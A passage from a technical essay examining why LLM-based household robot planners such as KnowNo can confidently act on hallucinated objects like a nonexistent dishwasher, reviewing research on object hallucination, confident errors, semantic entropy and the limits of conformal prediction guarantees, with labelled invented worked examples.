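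Earlier studies found that models attend less to the image when they name absent objects than when they name real ones. Zohrabi and colleagues attribute this difference to where the words appear in the caption. Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and absent objects tend to appear late. When the researchers compared words at the same position, attention was often as high for absent objects as for real ones, or higher. The gap also largely disappeared when they compared only first mentions. A model can therefore attend strongly to an image without the image having much effect on what it writes.

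To study the model's attention, Wang, Yang and colleagues covered the parts of the photograph that had received the most attention when the model named an absent object, then had it describe the photograph again. In about two thirds of cases, the object disappeared from the description. The model had misread something in the picture, such as a round, ceramic-looking patch that it called a bowl. In the remaining third, the attention moved to another part of the picture and the model still named the object, which was one that fitted the scene, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none. The researchers could often recover the names of the objects that were really there by decoding the model's internal state at those image regions, even though the model named the expected object instead.

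A planner could invent a dishwasher in either way. The 2-to-1 ratio comes from one fairly old model that was describing pictures, so the ratio could be quite different for a planner with a task to complete.

### Certain and wrong about known facts

The simplest defence of confidence scores is that a model makes things up when it lacks knowledge, and that its confidence is then low. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* by looking for general-knowledge questions that a language model could answer correctly, but answered wrongly and with certainty when the prompt was slightly different.

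In one study, a model counts as knowing an answer if it produces the correct one consistently over repeated attempts. The study then varied the text around the question. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. Another, which contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test.

They measured certainty in three ways:

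- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between the two most probable first tokens
- semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing

The researchers call a model "certain" if its score is on the confident side of a cut-off, which they chose to separate correct answers from wrong ones as well as possible. This standard is weaker than the word "certain" suggests, since in one test with the model Mistral, the cut-off for the first token's probability was only 0.5.

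Between 10 and 40% of the wrong answers were on the confident side of the cut-off. Many involved the same questions in both prompt versions, so these confident errors are more than random noise around the cut-off. For the model Llama on one set of questions, the overlap was 27% when the researchers used first-token probability, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

*HACK*, a longer follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), defined "knows" more exactly. The model had to answer correctly six times out of six, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. Llama, Gemma and Mistral passed this test on about two thirds of the questions in one dataset and one third in the other.

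The researchers then used more natural prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Across all prompt types, the models gave wrong answers to about 4 to 14% of the questions they "knew". For example, Llama normally answered "polar bear" when asked for Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

With the same three measures of certainty and the same kind of cut-off, 9 to 43% of the errors made under realistic prompts were high-certainty. Because errors were a small share of all answers, the models made confident mistakes on at most a few per cent of the questions whose answers they knew. That could still matter for a robot that carries out many steps a day.

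Further training to follow instructions made models more confident in their errors. About 20% of the errors from the basic version of Mistral had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was about as confident in its errors as one with 9 billion.

### Confidence about things in a picture

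Zhao and colleagues write that vision-language models identify an absent object as present "with near-100% certainty". That figure comes from an example in the introduction and isn't a measured average. The calibration errors they report show that the models' stated confidence is often unreliable, but those errors combine present and absent objects, and a calibration error doesn't measure how many wrong answers came with near-total confidence.

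In *VL-Calibration*, a study of confident wrong answers, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) argue that a single confidence score combines two sources of error. A model can misread the image, or it can read the image correctly and then reason badly. In either case, its expectations from text can hide how little it got from the image. To separate the two sources, they had models state separate confidence scores for their reading of the image and their reasoning.

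Researchers sampled 1,000 problems and checked by hand whether Qwen3-VL-4B had read each picture correctly. The model's stated confidence in its reading was high whether the reading was right or wrong. In another test, they removed the pictures from mathematics problems that couldn't be solved without them. The model's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70, which is still far too high for unsolvable problems.

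Across 13 benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B had an average calibration error of 0.42, mostly because it was overconfident. However, many of these benchmarks consist of difficult mathematics and geometry problems. On one of them, the model was right only 17% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.79. On A-OKVQA, which asks common-sense questions about everyday photographs, it was right 84% of the time and had a calibration error of only 0.02.

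A household robot's help trigger depends on confidence that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In this second result, the model's confidence hardly did so, despite being well calibrated. The researchers measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, and on A-OKVQA the figure was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

### Lower on average, but overlapping

Confidence still has some use. In both studies by Simhi and colleagues, correct answers were more certain than wrong ones overall, and this held at every cut-off the researchers plotted. The two groups overlapped, however, because some wrong answers had high certainty and many correct answers had low certainty.

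Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SECOND*, plotted the probabilities that LLaVA assigned to its answers on POPE. Correct answers clustered at high probabilities, while wrong answers were spread much more evenly over the whole range. If the spread were perfectly even, one wrong answer in ten would have a probability above 0.9.

*MAP* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a much clearer separation between present and absent objects than the other studies did. It recorded the highest probability that each object's name reached at any layer and position inside LLaVA-1.5 as the model described 3,000 images. Objects in the picture consistently reached higher values, while absent ones stayed uniformly low. However, these values come from steps before the final output, which is normally all that a help trigger reads.

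Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TruthLens*, compared models' internal states with their output probabilities, using captions that three models had written for 5,000 photographs. A simple classifier trained on the last internal state before the output clearly separated real from absent objects. The output probabilities of the same words separated them much less well. The models' internal states contained information about which objects were real, but much of it was missing from the output probabilities.

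Output scores also did worse than internal signals in other comparisons. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), four measures based on output probabilities were worse at detecting absent objects than a measure of how the model's attention was spread over the image. Zohrabi and colleagues cite a test in which a detector based on uncertainty was right only 51% of the time. That test used 200 images chosen to provoke hallucinations, so the detector would probably do better in the average case.

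As an invented example of such an overlap, suppose a planner takes 1,000 steps, 50 of which involve an absent object. It gives a score above 0.7 to 80% of the ordinary steps and 20% of the steps with absent objects, and the robot asks for help whenever the score is 0.7 or lower. The robot then asks 230 questions, 190 of them about ordinary steps. The other 40 catch hallucinations, but the robot still acts on 10 absent objects. A higher cut-off might catch some of these 10, but the robot would also ask more unnecessary questions.

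### From answers to plans

Nearly all of these measurements come from answering questions or describing pictures. The experiments by Simhi and colleagues are the furthest from robot planning because they involve no scene. They test facts that a model can learn in training, such as the national animal of Greenland, but a model can't learn the contents of a particular kitchen that way. The closest equivalent would be a planner that correctly says the scene description doesn't list a dishwasher, then includes one in its plan anyway. The studies show that a model can have the right information and still be confidently wrong, but their percentages don't predict how often a planner would do this.

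POPE does involve a scene, but the model answers direct questions about whether an object is there. A planner usually has to choose the next step, and it isn't asked whether the dishwasher exists. Caption experiments are closer to planning in this respect, because the model chooses which objects to mention, as a planner does when a task leaves many details unspecified.

The studies also measure confidence differently. Zhao and colleagues studied confidence that the model states in words or numbers, as did Xiao and colleagues, while KnowNo uses the probabilities of five answer letters. Zhao and colleagues found that stated confidence correlated fairly strongly with internal probability for InternVL2 on POPE (0.70 to 0.78), but hardly at all for Qwen-VL (0.06 to 0.11). Even the first-token probabilities in Simhi and colleagues' work aren't directly comparable with KnowNo's rescaled scores,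 where an option can score highly just because the other four are worse.

A planner that receives only text relies on a scene description instead of an image. If the description is complete, a missing entry is much stronger evidence of absence than an unclear photograph, and a model that gave it full weight would rarely invent a dishwasher. But this works only if the planner treats the list as complete, and many descriptions leave things out. If the perception module has wrongly listed a dishwasher, the evidence and the prior both favour its presence, so high confidence is the natural result.

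Most of the models in these experiments are also small or fairly old. In Zohrabi and colleagues' tests, 52% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained at least one absent object, compared with 25% for the newer Qwen3-VL. Newer planners may therefore invent fewer objects, but a lower error rate doesn't show whether they are less confident about the ones they still invent.

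## Why the request for help does not fire

If a planner gives a high score to a step that involves an absent object, the robot will usually act without asking. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The help trigger depends only on the planner's confidence scores.
2. The scores compare candidate next steps with one another and don't directly measure whether the objects in them exist.
3. The leading candidates may all take the same absent object for granted.
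4. If one candidate scores far above the others, it is the only one to pass the threshold.

Together, these premises imply that a robot can act on a hallucinated object without asking for help, but not that it always will. KnowNo is designed to trigger help requests based only on the scores, but the assumptions behind the candidates and the gaps between their scores can vary between planners and kitchens.

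### The dishwasher at a threshold of 0.30

Suppose a person says "put the knives in the dishwasher" in a kitchen that doesn't have one. The threshold is 0.30, as in the earlier example with 19 calibration cases, and the planner gives these invented scores:

| Option | Score | Passes 0.30? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the knives in the dishwasher | 0.94 | Yes |
| Put the knives in the drawer | 0.03 | No |
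| An option not listed here | 0.02 | No |
| The other two options together | 0.01 | No |

Only one option passes, so the robot sets off for the dishwasher. It would ask for help only if the threshold were 0.03 or lower.

The missing dishwasher may well have affected these scores. The same step might have scored 0.99 in a kitchen with a dishwasher. But the trigger depends only on whether a score is above or below 0.30, so a drop from 0.99 to 0.94 makes no difference.

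### How much doubt the trigger tolerates

KnowNo's scoring prompt ends with "Which option is correct? Answer with a single letter." It includes no question about whether the objects are present. A step that needs a missing dishwasher still can't be correct, so a good planner should give it a lower score. The scores can therefore reflect whether objects are present, but only together with everything else that makes a step right or wrong.

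A simple formula shows how little that influence may achieve. Imagine a planner that takes the chance of a missing dishwasher fully into account:

score = a × s₁ + (1 − a) × s₀

Here a is the planner's estimate of the chance that there is a dishwasher, s₁ is the score the step would get if there certainly were one, and s₀ is the score if there certainly weren't. Suppose s₁ is 0.99 and s₀ is 0.05. In the earlier example with the cabinet fronts, weighing the image correctly gave a 75% chance of a dishwasher:

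0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.755

The other options share the remaining 0.245, so none of them can reach 0.30. The robot acts without asking, even though there is a one-in-four chance the dishwasher doesn't exist.

The planner may act without asking for help even when its confidence in a step is only about 50%. Suppose the dishwasher step scores 0.52 and the drawer, the sink and "not listed" score 0.16 each. The dishwasher is still the only option above the threshold. The trigger works well when two readings of an instruction compete, but it can fail to fire when doubt is spread thinly over several alternatives.

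No study shows that planners combine these quantities this neatly, and many probably do worse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* cites evidence that a planner can rate a plan as highly feasible without having the information needed to carry it out.

### When the scene description is wrong

Suppose one kitchen has a dishwasher, which the detector reports, and another has only a cabinet, which the detector mistakes for a dishwasher. If the scenes are otherwise the same, a text-only planner receives the same list for both: knives, sink, sponge, dishwasher.

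If x₁ is the text from the first kitchen and x₂ is the text from the second, then x₁ = x₂, and for every function g:

g(x₁) = g(x₂)

The function could be the planner's confidence score, the help trigger or a written statement of how certain the planner is. If the planner samples answers at random, individual answers may differ, but their probabilities are the same in both kitchens. Nothing computed from the text alone can distinguish the two kitchens, so a larger or better-trained planner would have the same problem.

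At most, such a planner could know how often these lists are wrong. If one "dishwasher" entry in 20 is false, the planner should be 95% confident in each one, and it would have to ask about all 20 entries to be sure of catching the false one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* similarly argues that, for software agents, calibrating the model or combining several copies of it can't address uncertainty that comes from the agent's tools or environment.

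In *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, Mullen and Manocha (2024) used the vision-language model LLaVA to describe scenes for a robot in a kitchen and checked the descriptions by hand. LLaVA listed objects that weren't there in 4 of 20 scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and newer models may do better.

The argument requires the two texts to be identical, but in practice a false detection may leave traces. The scene graph might place the dishwasher halfway up a wall. The detector's scores could also help if the scene description included them. An unexpected object, such as a dishwasher in a list of bathroom furniture, might stand out too. A prior-consistent hallucination is less likely to leave such a trace, because a dishwasher is an ordinary entry in a list of kitchen objects.

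The argument also doesn't apply to a planner that receives the camera images directly. A photograph of a cabinet differs from one of a dishwasher, so the planner has some evidence to tell them apart. It may still misread the image, as the detector did.

### When the planner ignores a correct list

The planner can also use a dishwasher that the perception module correctly left off the list. Mullen and Manocha describe a robot whose owner wants a coffee cup. One of the planner's options is "pick up coffee cup", although the scene description doesn't include one. They report that a correct list doesn't always prevent these errors, which are more common when the person's command names the object. They don't say how often the errors occurred.

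The planner could have avoided this error, because the evidence was in its input. A simple text search for "coffee cup" in the list would have found no match. The help trigger doesn't make this check, so the robot asks for help only if the missing entry changes the planner's scores enough, which it may not. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, standard measures of uncertainty can fail to rise when retrieved text contradicts a model's answer. A planner that contradicts its own scene description is a similar case.

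There is a reasonable excuse for not trusting the list completely, which is that detectors also miss things. The table shows the four possible combinations:

| Dishwasher in the kitchen? | Dishwasher on the list? | What a planner that trusts the list would do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Use it, correctly |
| No | Yes | Use it, wrongly |
| No | No | Report that it is missing, correctly |
| Yes | No | Report that it is missing, wrongly |

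The two kitchens without an entry for a dishwasher also produce identical texts. A planner that treated every missing entry as proof of absence would refuse some good requests. Instead, the planner should be less confident about unlisted objects and ask about them. A score of 0.94 for a dishwasher that isn't on the list suggests that the list had very little effect.

### Can an option report the problem?

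KnowNo's choice "an option not listed here" could cover a missing object. But that single choice has to stand for every step the planner didn't generate, such as using the sink, washing the knives by hand, or telling the person there is no dishwasher.

GPT-3.5 is biased towards the last two letters, so even a high score for this option doesn't necessarily mean the planner has detected a missing object.

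The planner could also write an option such as "tell the person that there is no dishwasher", but KnowNo's prompt for the office kitchen does little to encourage this. In the sample tasks that show the planner what options look like, every option is a physical action, such as opening a drawer or picking up a can. In one sample, the counter holds bottled water, jalapeño chips and rice chips, but one of the four options is to pick up the kettle chips. That option is included as a wrong answer, but it still shows the planner that an option may name an object that isn't in the scene.

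Adding a report of the missing object to the options would make a correct response possible, although the scores would still decide what happens:

- If the dishwasher scores 0.55 and the report scores 0.40, both pass the 0.30 threshold and the robot asks for help.
- If the report scores 0.90, the robot tells the person about the problem without a help request. This is successful abstention, but it wouldn't appear in the help rate.
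- If the report scores only 0.03, the robot still heads for the dishwasher.

A falsely listed dishwasher would probably lead to the low score, because the report would contradict the planner's own scene description.

Some models ask questions even when the format doesn't allow it. When Mullen and Manocha tested GPT-4 Turbo, it frequently asked for clarification instead of writing a set of options. This limited its possible success rate in their experiment, because the method needs options to score. The tasks came from KnowNo and mostly involved unclear instructions, so the result is weak evidence about missing objects, but it does show that a sensible question can count as a failed response in a multiple-choice format.

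### When a request does fire

With the threshold fixed at 0.30, the robot's behaviour depends on how the rest of the score is distributed. All the scores below are invented, and in every row the kitchen has no dishwasher.

| Dishwasher | Other options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | Drawer 0.03, not listed 0.02 | Acts |
| 0.52 | Drawer 0.16, sink 0.16, not listed 0.16 | Acts |
| 0.52 | Sink 0.41, not listed 0.04 | Asks: dishwasher or sink? |
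| 0.60 | Not listed 0.35 | Asks: dishwasher or something else? |
| 0.06 | Not listed 0.90 | Asks the person for a step |

A rival object can therefore expose the error if it is plausible enough to receive a large share of the score. Washing the knives in the sink is a good alternative when the instruction is "clean the knives", but a much weaker one when the person asks for the dishwasher by name.

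Two competing options can also share the same mistake. Suppose the kitchen has no dishwasher, but the planner gives a probability of 0.50 to putting the knives in the dishwasher's top rack and 0.45 to putting them in its cutlery basket. The robot would ask where in the dishwasher the knives should go. It would not ask whether there is a dishwasher, because both options assume there is one, although someone standing in the kitchen would immediately see that there isn't.

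A question doesn't always correct the error, however. If the person wrongly believes there is a dishwasher, perhaps because they're giving instructions from another room, they may answer "the dishwasher, as I said". The robot then continues with the person's approval. KnowNo's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the person answers correctly or stops the robot.

Questions can also catch hallucinated objects by accident. A low threshold lets in irrelevant options, so the robot asks for help even when the instruction is clear. Liang and colleagues found that KnowNo built larger prediction sets than their own method and included irrelevant options more often. Some of its unnecessary questions could reveal that an object is missing, even though the planner was never uncertain about that object. Their method's higher threshold avoids some of these questions but also makes such accidental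 discoveries less likely.

Help requests can therefore catch a hallucinated object when another option gets enough of the score, or when the threshold is low enough for a weak alternative to pass, provided the person then notices the error.

### Asking the planner more than once

Repeating the same prompt to see whether the planner picks a different letter adds almost nothing, because the answers only estimate the probabilities that KnowNo already reads directly. If the dishwasher has a score of 0.94, the chance that ten random answers all choose it is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%, and the chance that at least nine do is about 88%.

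Changing the prompt is a better test. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a method that runs the planner 20 times, each time with a random selection of sample tasks in the prompt. In some scenarios, none of the 20 runs chose the correct option, so the estimated probability of that option was zero. As a result, the method sometimes stopped improving even when the robot was allowed to ask for more help. It also needed 20 times as much computation.

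The blocks and bowls in this experiment were on the table, so the failures didn't involve hallucinated objects. The experiment does show that a planner can make the same mistake across many prompts. All 20 runs used the same set of options, and only the choice between them varied. If all four written options had involved a missing dishwasher, every run would have had to choose one of them or "not listed".

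### Semantic entropy

A more refined approach lets the model write its answers freely and measures how much they differ in meaning. This is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on question answering. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "put the knives in the dishwasher" and "load the dishwasher with the knives" would form one group. The semantic entropy is then

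SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. In the simplest version, P(c) is just the share of the sampled answers in that group.

For example, if six of ten answers name the plastic bowl and four name the metal one, the semantic entropy is about 0.67. If nine name the dishwasher and one names the sink, it is about 0.33. If all ten name the dishwasher, it is 0, whether or not the kitchen has a dishwasher.

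Semantic entropy works well for the errors it is meant to detect. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations, meaning wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, one model, asked about the target of a cancer drug, sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average score of 0.79 for separating correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.69.

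Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy isn't suited to detecting consistent errors learned from training data. A planner's expectation of a dishwasher is slightly different, because it is correct for many kitchens but wrong for this one. But semantic entropy will be just as low if the planner names the dishwasher every time.

Their tests also differ from robot planning in the information the models had. The researchers left out the reference passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when they could read them. A planner with a correct scene description is closer to a model that can read the passage, so the results don't show how well semantic entropy would detect a planner that ignores its list.

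### Errors that stay the same

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied answers that are wrong every time. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. They tested how well different methods separated these errors from correct answers, using four language models and two sets of factual questions. The table uses the same measure as before, where 0.5 is chance.

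| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy performs poorly largely by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed. The drop for answer probabilities is more informative because the researchers didn't select the errors by probability. Answer probabilities are also closer to the scores that trigger a help request.

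On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, while the number of self-consistent errors (the same wrong answer repeated) stayed about the same or rose slightly. If planners follow this pattern, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of their remaining mistakes as models get larger. It is far from certain that they do, because the questions were about facts and didn't involve a visual scene.

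Asking a different model may help more than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap could be greater for household objects, because different models are likely to associate kitchens with dishwashers. If both models received the same false scene description, their agreement would not be evidence that the dishwasher existed.

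More efficient sampling doesn't solve the problem either. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) presents a way to estimate semantic entropy that needs only 59% as many samples for the same detection quality. It also uses more samples for harder prompts and fewer for easy ones. This could help a robot that has to decide quickly, but if the planner names the dishwasher every time, the estimate still falls to zero, only with fewer samples, and doesn't trigger a request for help.

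### After the first mistake

Once a planner has committed to a hallucinated dishwasher, its errors at later steps may be even harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a related effect in long written answers. It computed the semantic entropy of each false claim by comparing the original answer with 25 other answers to the same prompt. In four Qwen3 models, the entropy was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first one. There were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first ones.

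Part of this difference may come from how the study measured entropy. Each of the 25 other answers could support the claim, contradict it or not address it. If a later claim was so specific that none of the other answers mentioned it, the entropy would be low even though the model had never repeated the claim. The study covers only English text that models wrote from memory, and its comparison of semantic entropy includes no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

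A robot's plan could still follow the same pattern. Once it contains "open the dishwasher", steps such as "put the knives in the rack" and "close the door" follow naturally, and each could score highly on its own. Any doubt about the dishwasher would then be most visible at the first step that mentions it. Unlike a model writing from memory, a robot can look at the kitchen again before each step, so the planner has another chance to notice the error unless the detector mistakes the cabinet for a dishwasher again.

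## What the guarantee on task success covers

A KnowNo user can choose a success rate of 85%, and the robot should then complete at least 85% of its tasks. It could meet this target and still fail every time someone asks for an object that isn't there. Some of these failures fall outside the guarantee's assumptions, and the rest can occur without bringing the average success rate below 85%.

### The grounding assumption

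Ren and colleagues say their main limitation is that the guarantee assumes the objects are "fully grounded in the text input" to the planner, meaning the text matches the real scene. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover failures that start with a detector error, such as listing a cabinet as a dishwasher.

If a request refers to a missing dishwasher but the scene description is accurate, the assumption holds, and the task counts towards the success rate like any other.

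The guarantee applies only to tasks from the same source as the calibration cases, and none of KnowNo's listed instruction types involves a missing object. The researchers built the scenes to fit the requests. In the simulation, the table always held three blocks and three bowls, and the software built every goal from a template about blocks and bowls. In the sorting experiment, the person asked the robot to sort whatever was on the table. In the kitchen, the researchers chose three objects for the counter to suit the type of instruction, including some random distractors. The kitchen's 85% target therefore seems to apply to tasks whose objects are present.

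Different calibration data could extend the guarantee to detector errors. Conformal prediction requires a correct answer for each calibration case, but the scene description given to the planner doesn't have to be true. If people chose the correct answers by looking at the real kitchen instead of reading the description, "use the dishwasher" would be marked wrong when the listed dishwasher is actually a cabinet, and the guarantee would cover such errors. Ren and colleagues plan to include the perception module's uncertainty in future calibration.

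### An average over all tasks

Even with missing objects in the calibration data, the guarantee would be an average. Marginal coverage means that the prediction set contains the correct option at the chosen rate across all tasks together. Conditional coverage means that it does so within a particular kind of task, or even for each individual input:

marginal: P(correct option in set) ≥ 1 − ε

conditional: P(correct option in set, given the kind of task) ≥ 1 − ε

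*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

The same can happen with a robot:

overall coverage = (1 − p) × coverage on ordinary tasks + p × coverage on tasks with absent objects

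Let p be the share of tasks that involve an absent object. If p is 10%, a planner that covers 94.5% of ordinary tasks and none of the absent-object tasks still reaches 0.9 × 94.5%, or about 85%, overall. Whenever p is no larger than ε, the planner can fail on every absent-object task and still meet its target.

KnowNo's extra correction for the calibration sample protects the user against an unlucky sample, but the guarantee is still an average over all kinds of task.

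### Why coverage can't hold for every input

The same guarantee would be better if it held separately for every kitchen and every instruction, but Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that this is impossible in any useful form without further assumptions. The proof builds on earlier work by Lei and Wasserman.

To see how the proof works, suppose a robot encounters a kitchen unlike any in its calibration data. In one possible world, the correct response in nearly identical kitchens is to use the dishwasher, and in another it is to tell the person that there isn't one. If such kitchens are rare enough, the calibration data will almost certainly include none of them and so will look the same in both worlds. A method that guarantees coverage in both worlds therefore has to include both responses, and the same argument applies to every other option.

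Vovk showed that the prediction set must contain, on average, at least (1 − ε) times the number of options. With KnowNo's five options and an ε of 0.15, the average is at least 4.25, so the robot would ask for help almost every time.

The proof applies to inputs that never repeat exactly, such as measurements on a continuous scale. Text can repeat, and for a repeated input the software could restrict calibration to cases with identical text. With an ε of 0.15, this would take at least six cases with the same scene description and instruction, which is unrealistic for most household requests.

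Conditional coverage also becomes possible as the amount of data grows if we assume that similar inputs have similar correct answers. This assumption is risky for absent objects, because two scene descriptions can differ only in the word "dishwasher" and require opposite responses.

Barber and colleagues studied the weaker goal of guaranteeing coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of all tasks. A simple method is to lower the tolerated failure rate from ε to ε × δ. If ε is 0.15 and δ is 0.1, the robot may fail on at most 1.5% of all tasks. Even if every failure falls within one group of that size or larger, the robot fails on at most 15% of that group. For predictions of numbers such as blood pressure, they proved that no method can do much better than this if it has to protect every possible group. Protecting a few groups chosen in advance is much easier.

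### An example with 400 cases

Suppose an engineer collects 400 calibration cases, 40 of which involve absent objects. In those 40, the planner gives the correct option a score of at most 0.02, below its score in any of the 360 ordinary cases. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out KnowNo's extra correction for the calibration sample.

The nonconformity scores of the 360 ordinary cases take ranks 1 to 360, and those of the absent-object cases take ranks 361 to 400. The usual rank formula then gives the following results:

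| Tolerated failure rate ε | Cut-off rank | Ordinary cases covered | Absent-object cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 341 | 341 of 360 | 0 of 40 |
| 0.10 | 361 | 360 of 360 | 1 of 40 |
| 0.05 | 381 | 360 of 360 | 21 of 40 |
| 0.015 | 395 | 360 of 360 | 35 of 40 |

With an ε of 0.15, the planner covers 341 of the 400 cases, or just over 85%. It has met its target without covering a single case with an absent object. (The extra correction would raise the cut-off by about 15 ranks, which still wouldn't reach the absent-object cases.)

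With an ε of 0.05, the guarantee covers just over half of the absent-object cases. But the threshold is now 0.02 or lower for every task. At a threshold of 0.02, the robot asks for help whenever its leading option scores 0.92 or less, because the other four options then share at least 0.08 and at least one of them must reach 0.02. At the earlier threshold of 0.30, the robot acted alone whenever its leading option scored above 0.70.

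The last row uses the reduced failure rate of 0.015. At that rate, the method covers 35 of the 40 absent-object cases (87.5%), so it can catch most confident errors, but it also asks many needless questions about objects that are there.

If the correct option misses the threshold but two wrong options pass it, the robot can still ask for help, and the person can then stop the robot. This counts as a failure under the guarantee, although it is much better than acting on the error.

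High success rates can require frequent requests for help. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) simulated robots following route instructions through buildings and let the navigation model ask for the correct move whenever its prediction set was too large. The model completed 71.2% of routes without help and 91.1% when it asked at about a third of its decisions. Reaching 98.8% required asking at more than two thirds of them. The simulated helper never made a mistake, and a real person would probably lose patience well before answering that many questions.

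### A separate threshold for each kind of task

A natural response is to calibrate the two kinds of task separately with Mondrian conformal prediction, which applies the usual rank formula within each group. With an ε of 0.15, the cut-off rank is 307 for the 360 ordinary cases and 35 for the 40 absent-object cases. The planner then covers about 85% of the ordinary cases and 87.5% of the absent-object cases. The threshold for ordinary tasks is also at least as high as before, so the robot asks fewer needless questions about them.

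The software has to select the right threshold before the robot acts, which is difficult. If the software could already detect that the dishwasher was missing, the robot could tell the person.

Robotics researchers usually choose groups that the software can recognise in advance. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) groups situations by the robot's current state, its action and the kind of physical contact it is likely to make. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses learned groups, and warns that a single threshold can give very poor coverage in situations that are rare in the calibration data.

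For a household robot, one group could be tasks whose instructions name an object that the scene description doesn't list. The software can identify these with a text search. A request involving an unlisted dishwasher would go in this group, but if the detector had mislabeled a cabinet as a dishwasher, the request would still be grouped with the ordinary tasks.

Vovk's version of the method can avoid part of this problem because the group can also depend on the answer. The option "tell the person that the object is missing" could have its own threshold, based only on calibration cases in which it was correct. The software would compare this option with its own low threshold and all others with the ordinary one, without needing to know beforehand whether the dishwasher exists.

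A tiny score for reporting a missing object can still be useful, provided the score is even lower when the object is present. Suppose the dishwasher scores 0.94 and the report that it is missing scores 0.02. If both pass their thresholds, the robot asks for help. This works well if the report normally scores only 0.001 in kitchens that have a dishwasher. If it scores 0.02 there too, the robot will ask about every dishwasher.

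The groups can also overlap, as when a task takes place in a kitchen and involves a fragile object. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method that guarantees coverage for each of several overlapping groups, and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the groups depend on both the input and the answer. Someone still has to specify the groups in advance and collect enough examples of each. The stronger guarantee can make the robot ask more questions, because it can enlarge the prediction sets. In experiments for *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the method from Gibbs and colleagues produced sets that were much larger than necessary.

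### Scores that use context

Researchers can also change the score instead of the threshold. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025), Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues trained a small neural network to set a robot's safety margin from 20 features of its surroundings, such as the width of a passage and the number of obstacles nearby. In simulations with imperfect sensors, the robot reached its goal in 91.5% of trials, compared with 87.8% for standard conformal prediction with one fixed margin. Its paths were also shorter, because it kept a wide margin only where it needed one.

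A planner's score could use context in a similar way, for example by penalising options whose objects aren't on the list. This requires labelled examples of the errors, and features that differ when an object is absent. The guarantee is still an average, so better scores can reduce needless questions but don't guarantee a particular success rate when objects are missing.

Feliren and colleagues tried to train a score specifically for confident errors. Their network learned to enlarge the prediction set at steps where the navigation model was confident but gave the correct move a low probability. The sets grew for all four navigation models tested, but coverage rose for two and fell for two, by at most 0.6 percentage points.

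The choice of features may explain this. The network received several measures of the model's confidence, the number of possible moves, the step number and the target failure rate, none of which describes the building. Two equally confident steps could therefore give the network almost the same inputs even if one was right and the other wrong. This was a single test of one design, and Feliren and colleagues leave open whether another would work better.

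### Calibrating with absent objects

Both replies require someone to collect calibration data that includes absent objects. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could gather its calibration data in the user's home, with the person explaining what they wanted. Requests for missing objects would then appear at their natural rate, which may be low. If 2% of requests involve one, 400 cases will contain about eight, and an ε of 0.15 allows about 60 failures, which could include all eight.

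An engineer could deliberately add more cases with absent objects. If they made up 100 of the 400 cases, with the same scores as before, an ε of 0.15 would cover 41 of them. But the threshold would again be 0.02 or lower for every task, and the 85% guarantee would apply to a home where a quarter of all requests are for missing objects. To choose how many cases to add, the engineer needs to know roughly how often people will make such requests. The alternative is to use separate thresholds.

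Every case added to the calibration data also needs a correct answer based on the actual room. If someone labels a case from a description that falsely includes a dishwasher, they will mark "use the dishwasher" as correct, and the calibration will include the same error.

### When the robot's kitchen is different

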